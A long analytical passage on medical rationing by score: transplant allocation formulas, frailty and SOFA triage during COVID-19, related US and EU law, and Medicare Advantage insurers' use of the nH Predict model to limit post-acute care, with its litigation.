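Transplant services have the longest experience of ranking patients by score. American hospitals have used a score called MELD (Model for End-stage Liver Disease) to rank people waiting for a liver since 2002. Eurotransplant, which shares organs among eight European countries, followed in 2006. The original formula needs three blood tests:

MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

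Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, bilirubin rises when the liver stops clearing waste, and the INR rises when blood clots too slowly. A patient with a creatinine of 1 mg/dL, a bilirubin of 4 mg/dL and an INR of 2 scores 19. If the creatinine doubles, the score rises to 26 and the patient moves up the list.

MELD estimates the risk of dying without a transplant, so it serves the aim of treating those in greatest need first. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out that MELD ignores deaths after the transplant. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* warns that ranking by MELD can lead to futile transplants unless surgeons limit how ill a recipient may be. MELD's main advantage is simplicity, because any doctor can calculate it from routine results and researchers can check its forecasts within months.

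Even a short formula can disadvantage one group. Women tend to have less muscle than men, so they have less creatinine and receive lower scores when their kidneys work equally poorly. The newer American version, MELD 3.0, gives women 1.33 extra points. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American allocation scores, objects that this bonus lacks biological justification and conflicts with the aim of a purely objective score.

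*Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* argues that women on the waiting list still do worse than men under MELD 3.0, and that the score should count age. Among patients with scores above 34, about 65% of those aged 65 and over survived for 180 days, compared with 87.5% of those aged 18 to 35. MELD ranks patients by risk of death, so counting age would move older patients up the list.

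### Combining urgency with survival after a transplant

Lung transplant services began to look beyond urgency in 2005, when the United States adopted the lung allocation score. It used *T*, the number of days a patient could expect to live in the first year after a transplant, and *W*, the number the patient could expect to live in the next year without one:

score = 100 × (*T* − 2*W* + 730) / 1,095

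The constants put the score on a scale from 0 to 100. The formula doubles *W*, which gives urgency more weight than a simple calculation of benefit would. Suppose one patient can expect to live 100 days without a transplant and 300 with one, a gain of 200 days and a score of 76. A sicker patient who can expect 20 days without a transplant and 200 with one gains only 180 days but scores 81, and would get the lungs. Choosing a multiplier of 2 meant deciding how much total survival to give up to favor the sickest patients.

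In 2023 the United States replaced this formula with a composite score. Survival on the waiting list and survival for five years after a transplant each account for a quarter of the available points. The rest depend on factors such as blood group, height, whether the patient is a child, and distance from the donor.

A patient who can wait safely may get a different organ later. *Efficiency in Lung Transplant Allocation Strategies* (2018) therefore proposes judging a policy by the total time patients live, both on the waiting list and after transplant. Its model compares a transplant now with the patient's prospects if the surgeon waits, including the chance of a later transplant.

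Maximising survival and treating groups evenly can conflict less than one might expect. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026) simulated several policies for allocating donor hearts. The policies it proposes gained more years of life than a composite points score and spread transplants more evenly among patients with blood groups A, B and AB. However, patients with group O had the fewest transplants and the highest risk of death under every policy, partly because they can accept only group O hearts, which patients in the other groups can also accept.

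### The UK Transplant Benefit Score

Britain began ranking most liver patients by predicted benefit in March 2018. Until then, regional centres had received the livers and chosen recipients by need. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the new scheme as the first they know of to offer organs by a statistical prediction of benefit. It uses one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant:

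Transplant Benefit Score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the calculation uses 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, except that super-urgent patients come first and regional centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. The service also reserves a random tenth of the offers that would otherwise go by score for patients with certain complications, whom it ranks by waiting time on a separate list.

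Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. The longer record is less impressive. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list varied from year to year between 6% and 12%, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that any improvement came from measuring need better or from replacing regional lists with a national one. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these explanations.

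### Why younger patients scored lower

In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She had discovered by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. Her liver doctors knew little about the score and had no way to override it, and she could not appeal. She later found a web calculator that showed how strongly the score depended on age.

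The score counts only the first five years of survival because the developers did not have longer records readily available. Researchers later applied the models to synthetic data and data from 1,808 patients assessed at Scotland's liver transplant unit. The models predicted different survival for the older and younger groups, though both were equally ill by the standard measures of liver disease.

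| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Most recipients survive most of the five years, so expected survival with a transplant hardly differs between the groups. The score therefore depends mainly on how soon the models predict a patient will die without one. If a 30-year-old would live another 40 years with a new liver, the score counts at most 1,826 days, or five years. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that a scheme introduced to measure benefit mostly measures need. A patient group had warned about the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began.

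A longer time limit would help younger patients, though perhaps not all equally. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who had transplants with patients who did not, and estimated a gain of 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 at 30 to 49, 6.3 at 50 to 69 and 3.7 from 70 onwards. These estimates also count survival only up to a fixed time, so they probably understate the gain for the youngest, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. They still give little support to a score that estimates nearly twice as much benefit for people over 60 as for people under 50.

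The models also contained an error about liver cancer. The developers had built separate models for patients with and without it, using different data, so changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer" raised predicted survival without a transplant. Patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score in its first three years. A 2022 update corrected the error but kept the five-year limit.

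One liver specialist told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 had received them by other routes. Those figures disprove the specialist's claim, but they don't show that young patients had a fair chance, because they don't include how many were waiting. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites NHS figures from a BBC report showing that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than people over 60.

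Patient groups have since won a formal review, among them PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. PSC Support's *NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asked the reviewers to give more weight to years gained after the fifth and to reconsider the weight on age. According to PSC Support, the review's draft report of September 2025 recommended a public calculator, a right to appeal, and a simpler score based on need that no longer uses age as an unadjusted input.

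Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would follow. The charity was already worried about delay because the service had left some agreed changes undone for more than five years. The allocation policy in force from October 2025 still used the Transplant Benefit Score, which included age as an input.

### Frailty scores in March 2020

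Transplant services had years to test and revise their rules, but when COVID-19 reached Britain, hospitals had to decide within days who should have intensive care if beds ran short. In March 2020 NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the health service in England, published its *COVID-19 rapid guideline*. The guideline told hospitals to use the Clinical Frailty Scale to assess all adults for frailty on admission, regardless of age or whether they had COVID-19.

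The guideline's flowchart split patients at a score of 5. NICE also told doctors to discuss patients' wishes and consider their other illnesses, so the score was not meant to be the only basis for a decision. But a healthy 25-year-old with a learning disability might score 5 just for needing lifelong help with shopping, and still have an excellent chance of surviving pneumonia.

Disability groups saw the problem immediately. On 23 March, the National Autistic Society emailed Paul Chrisp, director of NICE's guideline centre, to object to frailty assessments for "all adults". Mencap, a learning disability charity, was "deeply troubled", according to Pavilion Health Today's *COVID-19*. In RCNi's *COVID-19 critical care guide updated*, the nurse and researcher Irene Tuffrey-Wijne explained that needing help with daily living does not mean someone cannot recover from a virus.

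By the Wednesday, NICE had changed the guideline. NICE now told hospitals not to use the scale for younger people, or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism, and to make the score part of a wider assessment. It was following new advice from the NHS's specialist frailty network, which had warned against using the scale in isolation. NICE clarified the wording again on 31 March.

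The revision removed a clear error, since the scale had counted long-standing dependence as evidence of failing health. But it provided no other score for the patients it excluded. Doctors had to assess these patients individually, and their own assumptions about disabled people's lives could still affect the decision.

### Organ-failure scores and Black patients

Many American triage plans used the SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score, which gives up to four points for failure in each of six organ systems. Doctors developed it to describe organ failure in intensive care, and triage planners later used it to predict death. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* found that many plans treated a score of 6 or more as a sign that survival was unlikely, but only 33% of the COVID-19 patients in its sample who scored that high died. Age alone predicted death better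 than SOFA in the COVID-19 sample, although SOFA did better in a database of earlier intensive care patients.

The score's errors also differed by race. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) found that among 95,549 intensive care patients, Black patients died less often than White patients with the same score. A triage plan that treated equal scores as equal risks would therefore have given some Black patients lower priority than their chances of survival justified.

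*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* reports the size of the error among patients on life support and what happened when researchers added age to the score. These results are from the patients used to develop the combined score.

| | Died | Predicted by SOFA | Predicted by SOFA and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 25.9% | 22.9% | 24.6% |
| Black patients | 20.5% | 23.6% | 22.7% |
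| Hispanic patients | 20.8% | 22.3% | 19.9% |

SOFA predicted about three more deaths per 100 Black patients than occurred, and three fewer per 100 White patients. Adding age reduced both errors but didn't eliminate them. In a second set of patients, SOFA overestimated deaths among Hispanic patients even more, predicting that 13.2% would die when 8.9% did. Adding age lowered the prediction to 11.9%.

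Other studies have found similar results. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* covered 2,320 patients at Yale's hospitals and found that Black patients were more likely than White patients to reach a score of 6. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black patients, but no significant difference in hospital deaths. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 intensive care patients in which three severity scores, including SOFA and a version of APACHE, overestimated deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

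Kidney disease probably explains part of the error. It is more common among Black Americans, and SOFA adds points for high creatinine even when it has been high for years. All these studies applied the score to records of patients whom hospitals had admitted and treated, so they show which patients a triage plan would have ranked too low, but not how many people hospitals actually turned away.

### Whether ranking by survival treats people equally

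SOFA's error was a wrong forecast, which better data could correct. But a correct forecast can also put some groups at a disadvantage. Suppose a ventilator would raise either of two patients' chances of surviving pneumonia from 20% to 80%. If they survive, one can expect to live another 30 years, and the other, who has a lifelong disability, can expect 15. A hospital that ranks patients by expected years of life gained will always give the ventilator to the first, because the expected gain is 18 years instead of nine.

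The same would happen to someone whose life expectancy is short because nobody treated their high blood pressure when they were young. Poor care shortened that person's life expectancy, and the hospital would then use that as a reason to refuse them the ventilator. Adjusting for quality of life can make matters worse. Narayanan and colleagues point out that it gives disabled people lower priority because of their disability, even when they would live just as long as anyone else.

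Narayanan and colleagues also object that calculation tends to favour total benefit over moral ideas that are harder to put into numbers. For example, some people think that a patient born with liver disease has a stronger claim than one who drank heavily, but no committee would want to decide how large the penalty for drinking should be. Doctors could instead predict whether a patient will drink again and treat drinking as a question of outcome. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* presents greater total benefit as the main advantage of such predictions, but notes that uncertainty has long made outcomes difficult to use in allocation policy.

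Advocates of ranking reply that ignoring survival does not remove disadvantage. A queue favours people with better access to care, and a lottery leads to more deaths, including among poor and disabled patients. They also point out that people can correct a written rule. Meredith could use a public calculator to see how age affected the result, but she could not have checked a surgeon's habits this way. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that designers could limit the liver score's age bias by first deciding what mix of ages among recipients would be fair, then maximising benefit within that limit.

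These replies support having some rule, but they do not show that it should count every remaining year of life. A narrower rule would be based only on whether patients will survive the present illness, or perhaps the next few months. The two patients with pneumonia would then have equal priority, and the hospital could draw lots between them. Near-term survival is also easier to predict than survival decades later, and depends less on a patient's wealth and past care.

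The narrower rule can ignore large differences in how long patients could live. If Leila and Joan were the only two patients, the rule would treat them as equals because their chances of survival would rise by the same 20 points, even though Leila could gain 50 years and Joan five. Some people would consider that fair, but the younger liver patients did not accept a limit of five years. A short horizon is easier to defend for a ventilator, which a patient needs for days or weeks in an emergency, than for a liver, which surgeons hope will last for decades.

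A hospital that prioritizes patients by near-term survival can still consider age. Age can help predict who will survive the next month, and leaving it out of SOFA made the forecasts for Black patients worse. Using age to estimate a patient's chance of surviving pneumonia is different from counting an older patient's survival for less because they have fewer years left.

### What the law requires

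American law already applies to triage scores. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services expressly applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use these characteristics and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

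The rule covers tools with or without AI, including paper flowcharts for triage, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains. An American hospital that followed a chart like NICE's would have to consider the chart's effect on disabled patients. The rule does not ban age or disability as an input, so a hospital could still try to justify a score that uses age to predict near-term survival.

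A federal court struck out the rule's gender identity provisions in October 2025. The following June, HHS (2026) told health organisations that the core protections remained in effect, and its accompanying notice confirmed that the rest of the rule was still in force. So the duties on decision support tools survived the ruling.

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Under the rule HHS issued in 2024, a hospital may not refuse treatment because it thinks a disabled person's life is worth less. It also may not limit someone's access to care by using a tool that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. Doctors may still decline to provide treatment they reasonably judge clinically inappropriate for the individual patient. Texas and other states have challenged the rule in court.

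The European Union's AI Act instead regulates systems according to their type and intended use. It lists systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, check the training data for bias and allow for human oversight. Many other clinical models will count as high-risk because they are medical devices that need outside certification. The Act does not cover a frailty score that a doctor works out by hand, even if the score determines who gets a bed, because the doctor is not using an AI system.

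These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for stand-alone systems. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the Council, which represents the member states, has also approved the new dates. The Act does not specify whether hospitals should favour the most lives, the most years of life or the greatest need.

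## The case insurers make for limiting coverage

A shortage of money can limit treatment, just as a shortage of beds can. An insurer has to cover all its members' care from a year's premiums or government payments, so if it spends a lot on care that achieves little, it must raise premiums or cut benefits. Most of the public evidence about how insurers use predictions comes from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, the American government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays each plan a set amount per member, and the plan pays for the member's care.

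Plans limit spending partly through prior authorisation, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treatment begins. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024. The dispute over algorithms mostly concerns post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that people receive after a hospital stay. This care is less dramatic than chemotherapy or a ventilator, but it is still expensive. In 2023 traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 in a rehabilitation hospital and $43,000 in a long-term acute care hospital.

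Insurers argue first that some of this care is unnecessary. Medicare covers a stay in a nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and cannot practically get it elsewhere. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) argues that Congress created private Medicare plans partly because they could control costs better than the government. Traditional Medicare pays nursing facilities by the day, so they have little financial reason to send patients home early. It is therefore reasonable for someone else to check whether a patient still needs to be there.

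Refusing to pay can also protect patients. In the version of the two-group example where the drug was toxic to frail people, an insurer that refused to cover it for them would have saved lives as well as money.

Insurers also argue that a written rule treats people more evenly than thousands of doctors using their own discretion. In practice, insurers applying the same Medicare criteria reach very different results. The US health department's inspector general examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. According to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% of Appealed SNF Admission* (2026), individual insurers denied from 0.4% to 23% of nursing facility requests. Some insurers may have sicker members or receive weaker requests, but that seems unlikely to explain a more than fiftyfold difference.

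### Why a budget differs from a shortage

When an insurer refuses to cover a nursing stay, the money may pay for someone else's care, much as a liver that a transplant service refuses to one patient goes to another. But the money may also lower premiums, fund extra benefits such as dental care, or become profit, and the patient cannot find out how it was used. Federal law partly limits how insurers can use the money by requiring Medicare Advantage plans to spend at least 85% of their revenue on care and quality improvement.

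Taxpayers probably do not save money overall, either. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest Medicare Advantage insurer, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited a projection that the government would spend $76 billion more on Medicare Advantage members that year than it would have if they had been in traditional Medicare.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It describes how savings influenced the amount of care that insurers reviewed. CVS calculated that denying prior authorisation for inpatient facilities had saved it more than $660 million in 2018. It later put aside a plan to require fewer authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". CVS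 also tested a model designed to maximise approvals and found that it approved too many cases the company thought should be denied. The documents do not show how many of the patients who were denied care needed it.

Errors also affect insurers and patients differently. An insurer that wrongly approves a nursing stay loses roughly the price of the stay, but one that wrongly refuses it loses little unless the patient appeals or ends up back in hospital. The risk of paying for a second hospital stay gives insurers some reason to avoid dangerous refusals. But they do not compensate a daughter who takes unpaid leave to provide care, or a patient who might have regained independence with another two weeks of physiotherapy.

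### A forecast of days in care

The best-documented dispute concerns nH Predict, a model that naviHealth used to plan post-acute care. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 and, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024. The model compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much function they will regain, what help they will need at home and how likely they are to return to hospital.

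An estimate of this kind can be right on average and still make a bad limit. Suppose five similar patients need 8, 11, 14, 20 and 32 days in a facility. A model that predicts the average, 17 days, for each of them is right about the group. But if the insurer stops paying after 17 days, two patients lose coverage while they still need care, one of them 15 days too early, and the three who leave sooner gain nothing from the unused days.

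The Senate report describes a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. A naviHealth document projected a stay of 16.6 days based on similar patients. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. The timing closely matches the forecast, but a single case cannot show that the forecast caused the denial.

Gene Lokken's family makes a similar complaint about UnitedHealthcare. Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and the family then paid for almost a year of care until he died. His estate and other members or their families allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. According to the Wisconsin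 Law Journal (2025), they claim that the model set unrealistic discharge dates and that the company restricted employees from departing from them.

Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, cites reporting by the news outlet STAT on internal naviHealth documents. The documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the model projected. For a 17-day forecast, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could let one person stay longer, but only by moving others out sooner. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the lawsuit also alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who did not follow the model.

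UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It says care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the model. The company describes the forecast as a planning aid that gives staff time to arrange home care or safety equipment before a patient leaves.

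Even if that account is accurate, the model can affect who loses coverage. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use it to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs the facility. A patient with a short forecast may therefore face a review, and a possible denial, sooner than an equally ill patient with a longer one. This can happen even if the physician who signs the denial never sees the forecast.

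### Whether the model raised denials

UnitedHealthcare did begin to deny far more post-acute care in these years. The Senate report gives the share of prior authorisation requests that it initially refused:

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The subcommittee's staff link the rise in nursing facility denials to naviHealth, and count 2022 as its first full year of managing these stays for UnitedHealthcare. UnitedHealth says naviHealth began some of this work in July 2019. The company was also introducing other software at the time. In tests of one such tool, reviewers worked faster and denied more requests, which the company attributed in its minutes to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". It is unclear from the minutes whether the tool caught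 real mistakes or made grounds for refusal easier to find.

UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals. Yet in June 2024 UnitedHealthcare denied 66% of requests for admission to these hospitals, its highest known denial rate, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. An insurer that wants to spend less can deny care without an algorithm, and banning nH Predict would not remove its incentive to do so.

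### What the appeal figures can show

The 90% error rate that news reports often attribute to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 patients might have had equally strong cases, or they might have accepted the denial because they knew they were well enough to go home.

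The inspector general's figures give a firmer estimate for the industry. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to nursing facilities. The 19 insurers denied 12% of them, patients and their doctors appealed against 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that came to appeal. Out of 1,000 requests, that gives:

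- 120 denials
- about 22 appeals
- about 21 reversals
- about 98 denials that nobody challenged.

Assuming every reversal corrected a mistake, about 17% of denials were wrong if all the unchallenged ones were right, and 95% were wrong if the unchallenged ones were wrong as often as the challenged ones. But some reversals may have followed new paperwork, in which case the first reviewer made a fair decision on an incomplete file. The inspector general still treats each reversal as a case where someone had to appeal to get medically necessary care that Medicare covered. The insurers' association, AHIP, objected to the findings, Connole reported.

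At UnitedHealthcare the reversal rate was 99.7%. This reflects badly on the company's review process, but it is weak evidence about nH Predict, because the requests date from June 2024 and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the model for any part of prior authorisation in May 2023. The lawsuit is mainly about when to stop paying for someone already in a facility, a later decision that the inspector general's figures do not cover.

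Reversals were less common for the more expensive kinds of care. ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* gives reversal rates of 36% for long-term acute care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation hospitals. The rate for rehabilitation hospitals ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that insurers apply a consistent rule.

None of these percentages measures the model's accuracy. Measuring it would require comparing predicted stays with the time patients needed, which the records may not include. If coverage ends on the predicted day and the patient goes home because the family cannot pay, the recorded stay will match the forecast even if the patient needed more time.

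Low appeal rates also give insurers less reason to correct their mistakes. With 18% of denials appealed and 95% of those reversed, about 83 of every 100 denials stand. In December 2022, according to the Senate report, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. A company could use such a model to withdraw bad denials before they hurt anyone, or to reverse denials only for patients likely to appeal.

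### Where the lawsuits stand

The Lokken case began in November 2023, and no court has yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealthcare promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, so the remaining question is whether it kept that promise.

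In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how the company developed and used nH Predict, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and its AI review board's oversight of the model. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. Outsiders could therefore learn what managers wanted the model to achieve without being able to test its forecasts.

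In May, Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members as a class, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may change, because at a September hearing the court extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to the others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, UnitedHealth Group denies wrongdoing and argues that the case is unsuitable for a class action.

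Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that one measure of the plaintiffs' loss is the amount members overpaid for their insurance, because they did not get the human review they had paid for. This measure is unusual for a dispute about medical care, since a member could have lost money without losing any care. Under it, the plaintiffs would not have to prove that the forecasts were inaccurate to win. Even a finding that UnitedHealth's physicians had wrongly sent people home would not necessarily defeat the company's case.

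Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) gave the plaintiffs until 22 December 2026 to file their final arguments for class certification. A third lawsuit accuses Cigna of using a system called PxDx that let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. That case concerns the speed of human review more than predictions about patients.

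### Rules on automated denials

Medicare's rules already forbid what the Lokken plaintiffs allege. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and decide medical necessity from each patient's circumstances. In a February 2024 memo, the Medicare agency told plans that they may use software to predict a length of stay, but must reassess the patient before ending post-acute care rather than rely on the prediction alone.

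Several states have passed laws with a similar aim. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician, not an algorithm, to make any denial based on medical necessity. A 2025 Texas law bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make all or part of an adverse decision. Arizona passed a law the same year requiring a medical director to personally review denials based on medical necessity. These laws do little for most people in Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state regulation of the plans.

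Requiring a human signature is also a limited safeguard. UnitedHealth says physicians already make every denial, so the company could claim to comply without changing anything. A signature does not show how long the physician spent on the file, whether a forecast prompted the review, or whether managers penalise staff whose patients stay too long. The Senate staff recommended rules to stop predictive tools from unduly pressuring reviewers, and audits of insurers whose denial rates jump. The inspector general wants Medicare to collect denial data by type of service and by contractor, which would at least let regulators see such jumps.

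The government has expanded prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which had required it for only a few services. The WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and Medicare planned to run it for six years. It covers selected services, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Technology companies review the requests using AI and other tools, but only a clinician can deny one.

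Medicare chose these services because it considered them prone to waste or fraud, and some carry risks for patients. The programme does not ration by predicted survival, and it excludes emergency care. But Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for their performance, so they have much the same incentive as a private insurer. A fall in spending would not by itself show that the programme worked, because wrongful denials also reduce spending. An evaluation would have to find out what happened to patients whose requests the companies refused.

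### What a survival cut-off would save

An insurer or hospital could go further and refuse intensive treatment to anyone whose predicted chance of survival fell below a threshold. In 1994, the SUPPORT investigators simulated such a rule using data on 4,301 of their seriously ill patients. The rule would have stopped life-sustaining treatment once a patient's estimated chance of surviving two months was 1% or less.

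Only 115 patients, or 2.7%, met that condition. Stopping their treatment would have avoided 10.8% of their hospital days. If these patients used about as many days each as everyone else, the rule would have saved roughly 0.3% of all hospital days in the study. About three quarters of the saving came from 12 patients, so the result depended on a few long stays. A higher threshold would save more days but deny treatment to more people who would have lived.

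Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2018) later found similar evidence on a much larger scale. In *Predictive modeling of U.S. health care spending in late life*, they used machine learning to estimate every Medicare patient's risk of dying within a year. People whose predicted risk was above 50% accounted for less than 5% of Medicare's spending. About a quarter of that spending goes to people in their last year of life, which is often taken as a sign of waste, but most of the people who died had not looked certain to die when doctors treated them.

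A cut-off for hopeless cases would therefore save an insurer little. To save more, the insurer has to spend less on patients who are likely to survive, for example by shortening their rehabilitation or sending them home instead of to a facility. CVS expected an AI programme aimed at nursing facility spending to save about $4 million a year. Within seven months, it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years. The insurer usually cannot argue that treating these patients would be futile, so it has to show that cheaper care would serve them equally well.

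### Paying more for frail members and covering less

Medicare pays Advantage plans more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. Without that adjustment, plans would lose money on sick people and have reason to avoid them. The adjustment also rewards a plan for recording as many diagnoses as it can. For most plans the formula doesn't include a frailty score, but Medicare adds a frailty payment for some programmes that care for people who would otherwise need a nursing home.

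A plan can therefore earn more by recording that a member has heart failure and dementia, then spend less by arguing that someone so ill would gain little from rehabilitation. Medicare's rules alone do not support that argument. Under a 2013 legal settlement, coverage depends on whether the patient needs skilled care, and a patient may qualify even if the care can only maintain their condition or slow its decline.

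The closest evidence that frail people are penalized concerns those who already live in nursing homes. According to the senators' letter, naviHealth denied them skilled nursing care more than three times as often as it denied other Medicare Advantage members. Its denial rate for residents was also nearly 50% higher than other insurers'. The first difference may have an innocent explanation, since residents already have some nursing care, but the second comparison includes only residents. Neither comparison shows what the plans had recorded about these people when claiming payment. A regulator could find out by comparing the diagnoses a plan submitted for a member with the reasons it later gave for refusing that member's care.

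Little public information exists about whether health insurers use biological age. UnitedHealth mentions length of stay, recovery and readmission in its description of nH Predict, but not biological age. In July 2026 the senators asked UnitedHealthcare to name every AI or predictive technology it uses to evaluate care. Medicare's payment formula does not count looking old as a diagnosis, so a plan could not use a score like FaceAge to raise the payments it receives. The plan could use the score to offer frail members help earlier, or to question whether they should have expensive treatment.

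## Whether frail patients do better with less intensive treatment

An insurer that questions expensive treatment for a frail member, and a doctor who offers the same person gentler treatment, may both assume that intensive treatment harms frail people or helps them little. If they are right, a frailty score is a fair guide to how much treatment someone should have. But frail people may die sooner and still gain as much from intensive treatment as anyone else, in which case a high score is no reason to withhold it.

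### What cohort studies can show

Cohort studies, which follow patients over time without assigning their treatment, leave little doubt that frailty predicts death. OncLive's *Dana-Farber Study Finds Frailty Strongly Predicts Survival in Older Adults* (2026) describes more than 1,000 patients with blood cancers, whose median age was 78. When the researchers judged frailty by signs such as weakness and weight loss, frail patients lived for a median of 24 months and robust patients for 92. With a frailty index, the medians were 26 and 75 months. About 90% of the patients rated their own performance status, oncologists' usual scale, as fairly good, yet the frailty tools classified 40% to 70% as frail or "pre-frail", so the tools evidently detected something that the usual scale had missed.

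Frail patients also tolerate treatment less well. *The Evolving Landscape in Multiple Myeloma* cites an analysis of 869 people with newly diagnosed myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The frail patients had more severe side effects and stopped treatment more often. After three years, 84% of the fit patients were alive, compared with 76% of those of intermediate fitness and 57% of the frail.

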